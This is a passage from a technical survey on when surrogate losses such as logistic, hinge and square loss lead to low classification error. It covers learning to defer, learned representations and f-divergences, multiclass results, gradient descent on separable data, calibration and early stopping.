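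The H-consistency bounds require $H$ to be complete and able to treat all options alike. When the cost is the expert's error, the logarithmic version has $\Gamma(t) = \sqrt{2t}$. For general costs, such as a fee for each use of the expert, Mao and colleagues prove a bound only for $\Psi(s) = 1 - s$, with $\Gamma(t) = (n+1)t$ for $n$ labels. Satisfying both criteria also means giving up convexity in the scores, because the loss takes the logarithm of the two shares' sum. The loss's minimizer may therefore be hard to find.

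They tested the losses on image classification (CIFAR-10H), hate-speech detection and reoffending prediction (COMPASS). The table gives the accuracy of classifier and expert together, in percent, averaged over three runs. The parameter $q$ selects a loss from the family between the logarithm and $1 - s$, and $q = 1$ gives $1 - s$.

| Surrogate | Bayes consistent | Succeeds on realizable data | CIFAR-10H | HateSpeech | COMPASS |
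|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | yes | no | 96.27 | 91.60 | 66.33 |
| One-vs-all | yes | no | 96.25 | 92.18 | 66.33 |
| Generalized cross-entropy | yes | no | 96.75 | 92.05 | 66.67 |
| New family, logarithm | yes | yes | 96.63 | 91.83 | 66.00 |
| New family, q = 0.7 | yes | yes | 96.80 | 92.20 | 66.17 |
| New family, q = 1 | yes | yes | 96.57 | 91.97 | 66.83 |

A member of the new family comes first on each dataset, but it beats the best loss with only one of the properties by 0.05, 0.02 and 0.16 percentage points, and the standard deviations of the winning entries are 0.25, 0.54 and 0.85. With three runs, these results are too close to distinguish the losses. The new family's proven advantage is also limited to realizable data, and real datasets like these are unlikely to be realizable.

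Later work extends both criteria to other forms of deferral. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) obtains both for two-stage training with several experts, provided that the only cost of deferring is the fee for using an expert. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) proves an H-consistency bound for a surrogate that weights costs differently in imbalanced problems. This bound also includes the gap terms, so users still have to consider how large those terms are for their model and data.

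## Repeating the check when the representation is learned too

An H-consistency bound includes gap terms that we can rarely estimate. But we can say exactly which surrogates work for one kind of restricted class, where the classifier's input is restricted but the classifier can be any function of that input.

*On Surrogate Loss Functions and f-Divergences* (Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, 2009) studies the case where the representation is learned along with the classifier. In the paper, a *quantizer* is a mapping from the input to a simpler *representation*. For example, sensors that send measurements to a central computer over slow links must first reduce each measurement to a few possible values. Keeping a few features out of many is another example. Training looks for the quantizer, from a permitted set, and the classifier working on its output that together give the lowest surrogate risk.

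If the representation is fixed, it takes the place of the input, and any calibrated loss leads to the best classifier for that representation. The earlier filter had to make the same decision for two kinds of messages, and minimizing the logistic loss led to the wrong decision because the filter could still give the two kinds different scores. If both kinds have the same representation, they get the same score. Since 47.5% of the messages are spam, the best logistic score is then negative, and the filter correctly flags nothing. With calibrated losses, the new difficulty arises only when training has to compare representations.

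### Room for one of two features

Suppose half of all messages are spam and the filter has room for only one of two features. Feature A gives the true label but flips it at random 20% of the time. Feature B gives the true label half the time and is blank otherwise.

With A, the best filter follows the feature and is wrong 20% of the time. With B, the best filter makes no mistakes on half of the messages and guesses on the other half, so it is wrong 25% of the time. A is therefore better for reducing the error rate.

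With A, every message is spam with probability 0.8 or 0.2, and the lowest logistic risk is about 0.500. With B, the loss can approach zero on half of the messages and averages at least $\ln 2$ on the blank ones, so the overall risk can approach about 0.347. Minimizing the logistic loss therefore selects B, even though its error rate is five points higher than A's.

| | Error rate | Hinge | Logistic | Squared | Exponential |
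|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 20% | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.640 | 0.800 |
| Feature B | 25% | 0.500 | 0.347 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Feature selected | A | A | B | B | B |

The logistic loss is calibrated and leads to the best classifier for each feature, but it ranks the two features in the wrong order. More data wouldn't help, because these are the exact risks, but a representation with room for both features would. If the flips and the blanks are independent, a filter with both features is wrong only 10% of the time, and its lowest logistic risk is 0.250.

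### What each loss counts as uncertainty

Write $Z$ for the representation and $\eta(z)$ for the probability of spam when $Z = z$. The lowest surrogate risk that any classifier on $Z$ can reach is

$$R_S(Z) = \mathbb{E}\big[H(\eta(Z))\big],$$

where $H(\eta)$ is the lowest conditional risk, as before. So once we fit the best classifier, each loss becomes a measure of how much uncertainty the representation leaves about the label.

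For the 0–1 loss, $H(\eta) = \min(\eta, 1-\eta)$, which is linear on each side of $\eta = 1/2$. A representation that leaves every message with a 25% chance of being spam therefore does as well as one that leaves half the messages with no chance and half with a 50% chance. For the logistic loss, $H$ is the binary entropy, which is curved. Its average is 0.562 in the first case and 0.347 in the second, so the logistic loss favors representations that concentrate the uncertainty in fewer messages.

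The curve also has an interpretation in terms of costs. Suppose letting spam through costs $1-c$ and deleting a wanted message costs $c$, so the filter should delete a message when its probability of being spam exceeds $c$. The binary entropy adds up the lowest expected costs over all such thresholds:

$$H(\eta) = \int_0^1 \frac{\min\{(1-c)\,\eta,\; c\,(1-\eta)\}}{c\,(1-c)}\,dc.$$

The 0–1 loss uses only the threshold $c = 1/2$, where A is the better feature in our example. A gives the lower loss for thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6, but B gives the lower loss outside that range, so B is better for many other purposes. For example, a filter that should delete only messages that are at least 90% likely to be spam can never delete anything with A, but it can delete half of the spam with B.

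With the logistic loss, the representation with the lowest risk is the one with the most *mutual information* with the label, which is how much seeing the representation reduces the label's entropy on average. Feature A has 0.28 bits and feature B has 0.50.

### From losses to distances between the classes

A representation separates the classes well if spam and wanted messages tend to have different values of $z$. Nguyen and colleagues show that every margin loss corresponds to one way of measuring this difference.

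Let $\mu(z)$ be the probability that a message is spam and has the value $z$, and $\pi(z)$ the probability that it is wanted and has the value $z$. An *f-divergence* measures how far apart $\mu$ and $\pi$ are by averaging a convex function $f$ of their ratio $u_z = \mu(z)/\pi(z)$:

$$I_f(\mu,\pi) = \sum_z f(u_z)\,\pi(z).$$

To connect this with a loss $\phi$, we write its lowest risk as a sum over the values of $z$ and take out the factor $\pi(z)$:

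$$R_S(Z) = \sum_z \inf_\alpha\big[\mu(z)\,\phi(\alpha) + \pi(z)\,\phi(-\alpha)\big] = \sum_z \pi(z)\,\inf_\alpha\big[u_z\,\phi(\alpha) + \phi(-\alpha)\big].$$

The last infimum depends only on the ratio. It is the lowest of many straight lines in that ratio, so it is concave and its negative is convex. If we define $f(u) = -\inf_\alpha[u\,\phi(\alpha) + \phi(-\alpha)]$, then $R_S(Z) = -I_f(\mu,\pi)$. Minimizing the surrogate risk over representations is therefore the same as maximizing an f-divergence.

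| Loss | Lowest risk | Name of the distance | Distance for A | Distance for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | ½(1 − V) | variational distance, V | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Hinge | 1 − V | variational distance, V | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Exponential | 1 − D | squared Hellinger distance (up to scale), D | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Squared | 1 − Δ | triangular discrimination, Δ | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| Logistic | ln 2 − C | capacitory discrimination, C | 0.193 | 0.347 |

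The variational distance $V$ is $\sum_z \lvert\mu(z)-\pi(z)\rvert$, and $D$ is $\sum_z (\sqrt{\mu(z)}-\sqrt{\pi(z)})^2$. For Feature A, $(\mu, \pi)$ is $(0.4, 0.1)$ at one value and $(0.1, 0.4)$ at the other, so $V = 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6$. For Feature B, $(\mu, \pi)$ is $(0.25, 0)$ at one value and $(0, 0.25)$ at another, and $\mu$ and $\pi$ are equal at the blank, so $V = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$.

The correspondence also works in reverse for some divergences. Nguyen and colleagues characterize the f-divergences that come from decreasing convex margin losses and show how to construct all such losses for each one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence doesn't come from any margin loss, because swapping the two classes changes its value. Its symmetric version, which adds the values in both directions, comes from the loss $e^{-m} - m - 1$, among others. Engineers had often chosen a divergence for convenience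 when designing quantizers, and this result lets them work out which losses, if any, correspond to it.

### Universal equivalence

Two losses are *universally equivalent* if, for every distribution, they rank every pair of representations the same way by the lowest risk achievable with each. This is a weaker condition than ranking every pair of predictors the same way. In the opening example, the hinge loss ranked three models in the reverse order of their error rates, but it is still universally equivalent to the 0–1 loss because its lowest risk with any representation is exactly twice the lowest error rate with that representation.

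All losses give the same ranking when one representation is a noisy version of the other, because a classifier given the original can add the noise itself. If A had 25% flips, we could reproduce it from B by replacing each blank with a coin toss, so no loss could rank A above B. With 20% flips, we can't reproduce either feature from the other, so different losses can rank them differently.

By varying the two features, we can find out when two losses always agree. Let A flip the label with probability $q$ and let B be blank with probability $\beta$. If we shift each loss so that its lowest value is zero, the features tie when

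$$H(q) = \beta\, H(1/2).$$

Two universally equivalent losses must have their ties at the same $\beta$, so $H(q)/H(1/2)$ must be the same for both at every $q$, which makes their curves proportional. At $q = 0.2$, the tie is at a blank rate of 40% for the 0–1 loss and about 72% for the logistic loss. Between those rates, minimizing the logistic loss selects the worse feature.

Nguyen and colleagues prove in general that two losses are universally equivalent if and only if the functions defining their divergences satisfy $f_1(u) = c f_2(u) + au + b$ with $c > 0$. The terms $au + b$ don't affect the ranking, because their average depends only on how common each class is, which is the same for every representation. To match the 0–1 loss, $f$ must be a positive multiple of $-\min(u,1)$ plus such terms.

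This leaves little choice among convex losses. The construction implies that, up to scaling and an added constant, a decreasing convex margin loss passes only if it equals the hinge loss at every margin above −1, though it may differ below that. Every such loss has a kink at margin 1, so none is smooth. The nonconvex sigmoid loss does pass, because its $H$ is the same tent-shaped function as the hinge loss's.

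A linear guarantee on excess error doesn't ensure that a surrogate selects the better feature either. The linear-core surrogate with logistic tails has such a guarantee, but its $H$ equals the hinge loss's $H$ plus twice the binary entropy. Its lowest risk is 1.401 with Feature A and 1.193 with Feature B, so minimizing it also selects Feature B, the worse feature. The guarantee compares the classifier's error with the Bayes risk for the full input, which the filter can't reach with either feature.

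Some smooth losses select the wrong feature only in a narrow range of cases. With $\gamma = 10$, the smoothed hinge loss from earlier has a lowest risk of 0.445 with A and 0.500 with B, so it selects A, the right feature. At this flip rate, it selects the wrong one only if B's blank rate is between 40% and 44.5%.

For the hinge loss, we also get a guarantee for imperfect training. We can split the excess hinge risk of a classifier on $Z$ into two parts:

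- how far its hinge risk is above the lowest possible with $Z$, which is at least its excess error among classifiers on $Z$;
- how far that lowest risk is above the lowest for any permitted representation, which is exactly twice the corresponding difference in error rates.

A pair's error rate exceeds the lowest error rate of any permitted pair by at most its excess hinge risk. Nguyen and colleagues use a general version of this inequality to prove that the trained pair's error rate approaches that lowest rate as the sample grows. They assume that the permitted classes grow suitably and that an oracle finds the pair with the lowest average loss on the sample.

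Kitagawa and colleagues arrived at the hinge loss under a different restriction, where the rules limited the filter's decisions but not the size of its scores. They needed $\psi(\theta)$ to be proportional to $\theta$. For convex calibrated losses, $\psi(\theta) = \phi(0) - H((1+\theta)/2)$, so this is equivalent to requiring $H$ to be a tent function.

### More than two classes

Duchi, Khosravi and Ruan (2016), in *Multiclass Classification, Information, Divergence, and Surrogate Risk*, extend the result to any number of classes. They work with the *pointwise Bayes risk*, which is the multiclass version of $H(\eta)$. For a vector $p$ of class probabilities, it is

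$$H_S(p) = \inf_u \sum_y p_y\,S(u,y).$$

Suppose a surrogate $S$ is calibrated for a target $T$. Duchi and colleagues prove that approaching the lowest surrogate risk leads to the lowest target risk, for every distribution and every set of permitted representations, if and only if

$$H_S(p) = a\,H_T(p) + b\cdot p + c$$

for some $a > 0$, a fixed vector $b$ and a constant $c$. In the terms of the previous sections, this is H-consistency for every class that consists of all classifiers on some set of representations. The term $b \cdot p$ averages to the same value for every representation, as $au + b$ did above.

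To show that the condition is necessary, Duchi and colleagues start with two lists of probability vectors that have the same length and average. They add suitable entries to both lists, then construct a single distribution with two representations, one that leaves the probabilities in the first list and one that leaves those in the second. If the two pointwise Bayes risks had different shapes, the losses would rank the representations differently for some pair of lists. Our two features are a simple case. A leaves a 20% or 80% chance of spam, B leaves 0%, 50% or 100%, and both average to 50%.

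For the 0–1 loss with $k$ classes, the pointwise Bayes risk is $1 - \max_y p_y$. The pointwise Bayes risk of Lee, Lin and Wahba's hinge loss is $k$ times this, so that loss passes the check. For the multinomial logistic loss, it is the Shannon entropy, $-\sum_y p_y \ln p_y$, which is curved everywhere. For any target with finitely many decisions, the pointwise Bayes risk is the lowest of finitely many linear functions, so its graph has flat faces. The logistic loss therefore fails the check for all such targets, including abstention and the distance between priorities, even though it is calibrated for them.

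The Crammer–Singer loss passes the check for the target that assigns a loss of 1/2 to abstaining, although it isn't calibrated for the 0–1 loss. Its pointwise Bayes risk is the smaller of 1 and $2(1 - \max_y p_y)$, which is exactly twice the target's. Since it is also calibrated for that target, it remains consistent for that target when training chooses the representation too.

The Weston–Watkins loss does not give the same result as the hinge loss of Lee, Lin and Wahba, although Duchi and colleagues also state that it does. With class probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, the pointwise Bayes risk of the Lee, Lin and Wahba loss is $3 \times 0.55 = 1.65$. The Weston–Watkins loss has a risk of 1.45 at the tied scores from the earlier example, $(1, 1, 0)$, so its pointwise Bayes risk is at most 1.45, and that Bayes risk doesn't have the required shape.

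They also show how to construct a convex loss with any given pointwise Bayes risk. For the 0–1 loss, this gives

$$S(u,y) = 1 - u_y + \max_{l}\left\{\frac{u_{(1)} + \cdots + u_{(l)}}{l} - \frac{1}{l}\right\},$$

where $u_{(1)}, u_{(2)}, \ldots$ are the scores in descending order. With two classes, the margin is the true class's score minus the other's. The loss is then half the hinge loss for margins above −1 and has a steeper slope below that, which fits the description of convex losses above.

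In *On Loss Functions and Regret Bounds for Multi-category Classification*, Tan and Zhang (2020) construct two more hinge-like losses with the same pointwise Bayes risk as the 0–1 loss. The new losses are never higher than the corresponding earlier ones and have fewer kinks. They also prove that any loss with this pointwise Bayes risk has a bound on excess error and is therefore calibrated. The scores still need a suitable decoding rule. For example, the increasing loss $\max(0, 1+m)$ has the same pointwise Bayes risk as the hinge loss but works only with the labels reversed.

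### How much the wrong representation can cost

For two classes, we can limit the damage from choosing a representation by its logistic risk. Let $e$ be the lowest error rate that any permitted representation allows, and $e'$ the lowest error rate with the representation that has the smallest logistic risk. Three facts give the limit:

- A representation with error $e$ has a logistic risk of at most $h(e)$, where $h$ is the binary entropy, because spreading the uncertainty evenly maximizes the average entropy.
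- The selected representation has no higher a logistic risk than that one.
- A representation with error $e'$ has a logistic risk of at least $2e'\ln 2$, because the entropy curve lies on or above a tent of the same height.

Together, they imply that $e' \le h(e)/(2\ln 2)$. The same argument works for the other losses in the table below.

| Lowest possible error | Hinge | Squared | Logistic | Exponential |
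|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 32.0% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| 5% | 5% | 9.5% | 14.3% | 21.8% |
| 1% | 1% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 9.9% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These limits can't be improved, because features like A and B come arbitrarily close to them. For the logistic loss, the two error rates differ most when $e$ is 20%, by about 16 percentage points. If some permitted representation allows perfect classification, minimizing any of the four losses selects one that does.

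### How far this reaches neural networks

In a neural network, we can treat the hidden layers as the representation and the last layer as the classifier. Most classification networks are trained with cross-entropy, which fails the test. The theorems cover all distributions and all sets of permitted representations, so they prove that training with cross-entropy can produce a poor representation, but not that it usually does.

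Cross-entropy can select the wrong representation only if the network has to give up some information about the label to keep other information. If its hidden layers can keep everything about the label, ordinary Bayes consistency applies and any calibrated loss works. The choice between A and B arose because the filter could keep only one feature. Similar choices are more likely when a model has to compress its input into a few bits or use only a few measurements. Even then, by the limits above, cross-entropy's choice adds little error if some permitted representation allows a very low error rate.

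The guarantee for hinge-like losses is also limited because it assumes that any function of the representation can serve as the classifier, while a network's last layer is usually linear. On the four points in the earlier example, minimizing the hinge loss gave a line with the wrong slope even though the representation was fixed. Duchi and colleagues say that their result doesn't cover classifiers from a finite-dimensional space, such as linear ones, and describe this as a longstanding problem.

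Limiting the classifier can change which representation is best, even for the target loss itself. *Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) shows this with a fairness constraint. Suppose there are two equally large groups of people, and half of each group has a positive label. One test flips each person's label with probability 20%. Another is always right for one group and flips labels in the other with probability 40%. Neither test reveals the group, so without constraints the best classifier has an error rate of 20% with either test.

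If we also require *equalized odds*, people with the same true label must have the same chance of a positive prediction in both groups. The first test meets this requirement automatically and still allows an error rate of 20%. Any rule that uses the second test's result violates the requirement, so the permitted rules must ignore the result, and the error rate is 50%. Van Rooyen proves that adding noise to a representation still can't help under constraints of this kind. He leaves computational limits on the classifier, which matter more for neural networks, to future work.

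## Checking whether training reaches the surrogate's minimum

The guarantee for learned representations assumed an oracle that finds the lowest average loss on the sample. Real training uses an algorithm such as gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest and may stop before reaching that minimum. So the first step of the original inference, that training minimizes the surrogate, needs a separate check.

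### Three sources of excess surrogate risk

Let $f$ be the trained model and $\hat f$ the member of $H$ with the lowest average surrogate loss on the training sample. We can split the excess surrogate risk into three parts:

$$R_S(f) - R_S^* = \underbrace{R_S(f) - R_S(\hat f)}_{\text{optimization}} + \underbrace{R_S(\hat f) - R^*_{S,H}}_{\text{finite sample}} + \underbrace{R^*_{S,H} - R_S^*}_{\text{approximation}}.$$

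The consistency theorems don't bound any of these parts. The ψ-transform converts their sum, however large, into a bound on the excess error. An H-consistency bound starts from the first two parts but adds a minimizability gap, which equals the approximation error when the class is complete.

Other results bound the last two parts. *On Excess Risk Convergence Rates of Neural Network Classifiers* (Ko, Suh and Huo, 2023) studies networks that exactly minimize the average logistic loss on $n$ examples. It assumes that networks can approximate the true label probabilities well, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of input features. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its bound on the excess error shrinks at a rate between $n^{-1/6}$ and $n^{-1/3}$, so halving the bound takes between 8 and 64 times as much data. The rate is faster when fewer inputs have label probabilities close to even.

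Shen, Jiao and colleagues (2021) compare excess risk bounds for several losses in *Non-asymptotic Excess Risk Bounds for Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The constant in their bound grows polynomially with the number of input features for the logistic and hinge losses, but exponentially for the exponential loss, which can be a much steeper function. All three losses are calibrated, so a calibration check would not reveal this difference.

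Both papers assume the sample minimizer $\hat f$ is available. Mahdavi and colleagues did account for optimization error, but only for a convex problem with bounded predictors. In a large model trained with the logistic loss, $\hat f$ may not exist.

### Training data that a linear score can separate

A training set is *linearly separable* if some linear score gives every example the right sign. A set with at least as many linearly independent features as examples is always separable, even with random labels. Scaling up a separating score brings the average logistic loss as close to zero as we like, but the loss never reaches zero with finite weights.

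We can see how gradient descent behaves from a single weight $w$ and a single example with margin $w$. For large margins the logistic loss is close to $e^{-w}$, so use that instead. If the steps are very small, the weight grows at the rate $e^{-w}$. Starting from zero, this gives

$$w(t) = \ln(1+t), \qquad \text{loss} = \frac{1}{1+t}.$$

After 1,000 units of time the weight is 6.9 and the loss is 0.001. After a million, the loss is a thousand times smaller, but the weight has only doubled.

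With many examples and features, the direction of the weights also matters. Each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks roughly as $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is its margin, so an example with margin 20 contributes less than a twenty-thousandth as much as one with margin 10. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary come to determine the direction of the weights. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that this direction approaches that of the *maximum-margin separator*, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

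Their theorem assumes separable data, a linear score without a separate intercept, a small enough fixed step size, and a smooth decreasing loss whose slope shrinks exponentially at large margins. The starting point doesn't matter. After $t$ steps the weights are

$$w(t) = \hat w \ln t + \rho(t),$$

where $\hat w$ points in the maximum-margin direction and $\rho(t)$ grows at most like $\ln\ln t$. The training loss falls like $1/t$, but for almost every dataset the error in the direction falls only like $1/\ln t$. Going from a thousand steps to a million roughly halves it. The classifier can thus keep changing long after the training loss has become negligible.

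The training loss approaches zero along every separating direction, so the algorithm determines which one we get. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, the optimizer Adam also reached zero training error but didn't converge to the maximum-margin separator. Calibration is a property of the loss, so we can't use it to distinguish these two outcomes.

The theorem applies exactly to deep networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer whose inputs no longer change. But the weights of real networks also grow. *Cut your Losses with Squentropy*, a 2023 paper on a loss that adds the square loss to cross-entropy, reports much larger weight norms throughout training under cross-entropy alone than under the combined loss.

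### Held-out loss that rises while the error falls

If the maximum-margin separator misclassifies an example outside the training set, the example's margin becomes more negative as the weights grow, and its logistic loss grows like $\ln t$. One such example in a validation set makes the validation loss grow without limit, even if the error rate is improving.

Soudry and colleagues observed this pattern in a convolutional network trained with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10:

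| Epoch | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss, which estimates the surrogate's risk, more than doubled. The network at epoch 50 had the lowest validation loss in the table but the highest error rate. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees a low error only when the surrogate risk is close to its minimum.

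Much of a rise in surrogate risk on new examples can come from the size of the scores. Suppose a binary classifier is wrong on 10% of new examples and all its scores are ±2.2. Its logistic risk is 0.325. With more training, the error falls to 8% but the scores grow to ±15, and the logistic risk rises to 1.20. If we divide every score by about 6, no predicted label changes and the risk drops to 0.279, lower than before the extra training.

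Guo, Pleiss and colleagues made the pattern widely known in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. After they lowered the learning rate early in training, the test log loss got worse until training ended, while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. They concluded that training was trading accurate probabilities for better classification. Their remedy, *temperature scaling*, divides all the scores by a single number chosen on held-out data, as in the example above. *Small Data, Big Decisions* (2020) reports that repeating this adjustment during training can keep the held-out log loss from rising without early stopping, even for models far larger than their training sets.

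Later experiments largely agree. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020), the test log loss of a 50-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy rose sharply late in training. *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors* (2023) splits the validation loss into the part due to miscalibration, where predicted probabilities don't match observed frequencies, and the rest. Only the first part rose, and accuracy stayed constant. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) found that late in training the calibration error went to zero on the training data but approached the error rate on the test data. The network classifies the training examples correctly, so its high confidence is justified there, and the problem comes from the finite sample.

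This effect doesn't always occur. In *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024), the overall test loss kept falling, and only the loss on misclassified images rose after epoch 350. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues found that the newest image classifiers of the time were among the best calibrated, especially those without convolutions.

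Soudry and colleagues advise using validation error instead of validation loss to decide when to stop training. The focal-loss experiments support this if we only care about errors. Stopping cross-entropy training when validation calibration was best improved calibration on the test set, but the test error was significantly higher.

### Noisy labels and early stopping

Suppose each label is flipped with probability 0.2. The best logistic score is then $\pm\ln 4 \approx \pm 1.39$, with a logistic risk of 0.500. A classifier that always gives the more probable label, but with scores of ±10, has a logistic risk of 2.0. If the training data are separable, gradient descent keeps increasing the scores, because once every training example is classified correctly, larger scores always reduce the training loss.

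*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for linear scores, the logistic risk goes to infinity as gradient descent continues, and the calibration error stays above a positive constant. The paper assumes Gaussian features and label probabilities that follow a logistic model, so the class of linear scores contains the surrogate's ideal score. It also assumes at least as many features as examples, which makes the training data separable despite the noise.

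Overly large scores alone don't raise the error rate, but a classifier that fits every training label also fits the flipped ones, which can raise it. In *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021) show this with a single input feature, for rules that fit every training label and don't change the label between neighbouring training points that share it. If 20% of labels are flipped, about 4% of new inputs fall between two neighbours that both have flipped labels. The rule is wrong on 80% of these inputs instead of 20%, which adds 2.4 percentage points to the error rate. More data brings the neighbours closer together but doesn't reduce the 4%.

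With many features, fitting every training label can do less harm, and researchers have found settings where it does almost none. Wu and colleagues identify others where it is harmful. Suppose the number of independent features exceeds the number of training examples, $n$, by a factor of about $\ln n$, and only a few directions in feature space affect the label. Then, with high probability, every linear classifier that fits all the training labels has an excess error of at least a constant times $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$. Going from a thousand examples to a trillion would only halve this lower bound.

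Stopping early avoids both problems in theory. Under the same Gaussian and logistic assumptions, Wu and colleagues prove that gradient descent with a well-chosen stopping time approaches the lowest logistic risk as the sample grows. The excess error then goes to zero because the logistic loss is calibrated, and under further mild conditions the required sample size is only polynomial. The proof's stopping time depends on the unknown true weights, so in practice we would have to choose it with held-out data.

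Ji and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units. The inputs must be bounded, but the label probabilities are unrestricted. Gradient descent starts from random weights and trains only those into the hidden layer. It runs for a limited number of steps, and the procedure keeps the weights from the step with the lowest training loss. As the sample, the width and the training time grow together, the logistic risk, the error rate and the predicted probabilities all approach their ideal values. The proof adds up the errors from approximation, optimization and the finite sample, then applies calibration to the total. This makes it one of the few results that cover every step from training to the intended objective.

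But the proof relies on enormous networks. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, reaching an excess logistic risk of 0.01 takes about 10,000 examples but $10^{16}$ hidden units, or over $10^{26}$ if we don't know in advance how far the weights should move. As we saw earlier, an excess risk of 0.01 still allows an excess error of up to 14 percentage points. Ji and colleagues prove that these widths are sufficient, but they don't show that the networks need to be this wide or that training needs to stop early.

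Early stopping also changes what training minimizes. For any smooth convex loss, Wu and colleagues compare the weights after $t$ steps of size $\eta$, starting from zero, with the minimizer of

$$\text{average loss} + \frac{1}{2\eta t}\,\|w\|^2.$$

The weight vector of an early-stopped model is at most 45 degrees from the one that minimizes the surrogate loss plus a penalty on large weights, and their lengths differ by a factor of at most 3.42. So early stopping roughly solves the penalized problem rather than minimizing the surrogate alone.

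In a simulation by Wu and colleagues with 2,000 features and 1,000 examples, both the logistic risk and the error rate got worse once the model began to fit every label. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, only the loss got worse. Label noise is a plausible reason for the difference. *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy* (Hui and Belkin, 2020) reports a network that classifies 99.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so very few of the labels can be unpredictable.

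### Square loss against cross-entropy

Hui and Belkin asked whether cross-entropy should remain the default loss for classification. They trained ten kinds of network on text, speech and image datasets with both cross-entropy and the square loss, averaging five runs for each. By their count, the square loss did at least as well on 22 of 28 tasks. The table gives some of the accuracies, in percent.

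| Dataset | Classes | Network | Square loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 2 | BERT | 83.8 | 82.1 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 2 | LSTM+CNN | 73.2 | 69.4 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2 | BERT | 94.0 | 93.9 |
| enwik8 (Wikipedia text) | 204 | Transformer-XL | 76.7 | 77.5 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 96.3 |
| ImageNet (images) | 1,000 | ResNet-50 | 76.2 | 76.1 |
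| ImageNet (images) | 1,000 | EfficientNet | 74.6 | 77.0 |

On the speech dataset Librispeech, the square loss lowered one network's word error rate from 10.6% to 9.8% but raised another's from 9.2% to 9.4%. On most tasks, the two losses gave results within half a percentage point of each other. The largest gain, 3.8 points, was on MRPC, which has only 1,700 test examples.

Both losses are Bayes consistent for the error rate, so these results can't test whether consistency predicts accuracy. The square loss is minimized when each class's score equals its probability, which gives the most probable class the highest score. Consistency implies that both losses reach the same error in the limit, but not which one has lower error before then.

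The comparison is also hard to interpret because Hui and Belkin had to change more than the loss. They raised the learning rate for the square loss but kept the other settings that earlier researchers had tuned for cross-entropy, which probably favoured cross-entropy. They also removed the softmax layer, because it seemed to slow training with the square loss.

*SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) offers an explanation for the slow training. In an idealized model without noise, let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the correct one of $K$ classes. With softmax, the square loss multiplies the speed of learning under cross-entropy by

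$$\frac{K}{K-1}\,p\,(1-p).$$

At the start $p = 1/K$, so the factor is $1/K$, and with 1,000 classes learning begins a thousand times more slowly. The square loss is consistent whether or not the model uses softmax, since the true probabilities minimize it in both cases. According to the paper, a model without softmax also doesn't output probabilities, so we can't compare it on log loss with a model trained with cross-entropy.

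For most tasks with many classes, Hui and Belkin rescaled the square loss as well. On ImageNet they gave the true class a target score of 30 instead of 1 and multiplied its term in the loss by 15. A class with probability $p$ then has the best score

$$\frac{15p \times 30}{15p + (1-p)},$$

which still increases with $p$, so the rescaled loss is also consistent. They rescaled it to speed up training. Their settings show no rescaling for enwik8, despite its 204 classes, and there the square loss did worse. *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (2021) also reports that the plain square loss struggles with many classes, and represents the classes by evenly spaced points instead. With so many versions of the loss, a result for one of them says little about "the square loss" in general.

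The stopping rule is another complication. Hui and Belkin stopped training with cross-entropy when validation accuracy hadn't improved for five epochs, and for the square loss they used either the same rule or the same number of epochs. The target, accuracy, therefore helped choose the final model. This means the experiment compares two complete training procedures, neither of which simply minimizes its surrogate.

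The focal-loss paper handled stopping more carefully by choosing three versions of each model, one each by validation accuracy, log loss and calibration error. Focal loss had higher test accuracy than cross-entropy in all three cases. The stopping rule is therefore unlikely to explain that result, though the comparison covers only one type of network on CIFAR-10.

*Super-fast Rates of Convergence for Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) proves that networks minimizing the square loss converge fast when no label probabilities are close to even, and presents this as some theoretical support for Hui and Belkin's results. But a fast rate for one loss doesn't show that another is slower. The 2026 experiments with linear-core surrogates, described earlier, did compare accuracies and gave some evidence favoring the new loss over cross-entropy.

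Few experiments have tested whether consistency matters by comparing a consistent loss with an inconsistent one, and their results are mixed. The consistent surrogate for disagreement discrepancy usually beat the two inconsistent ones, while the inconsistent Crammer–Singer loss beat a consistent loss on linear models. A cleaner experiment would use artificial data with known label probabilities and tune each loss separately. We could then measure how far each model is from its surrogate's minimum and separate the errors due to the loss from those due to training.

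## Deciding whether a passed check makes the target the real objective

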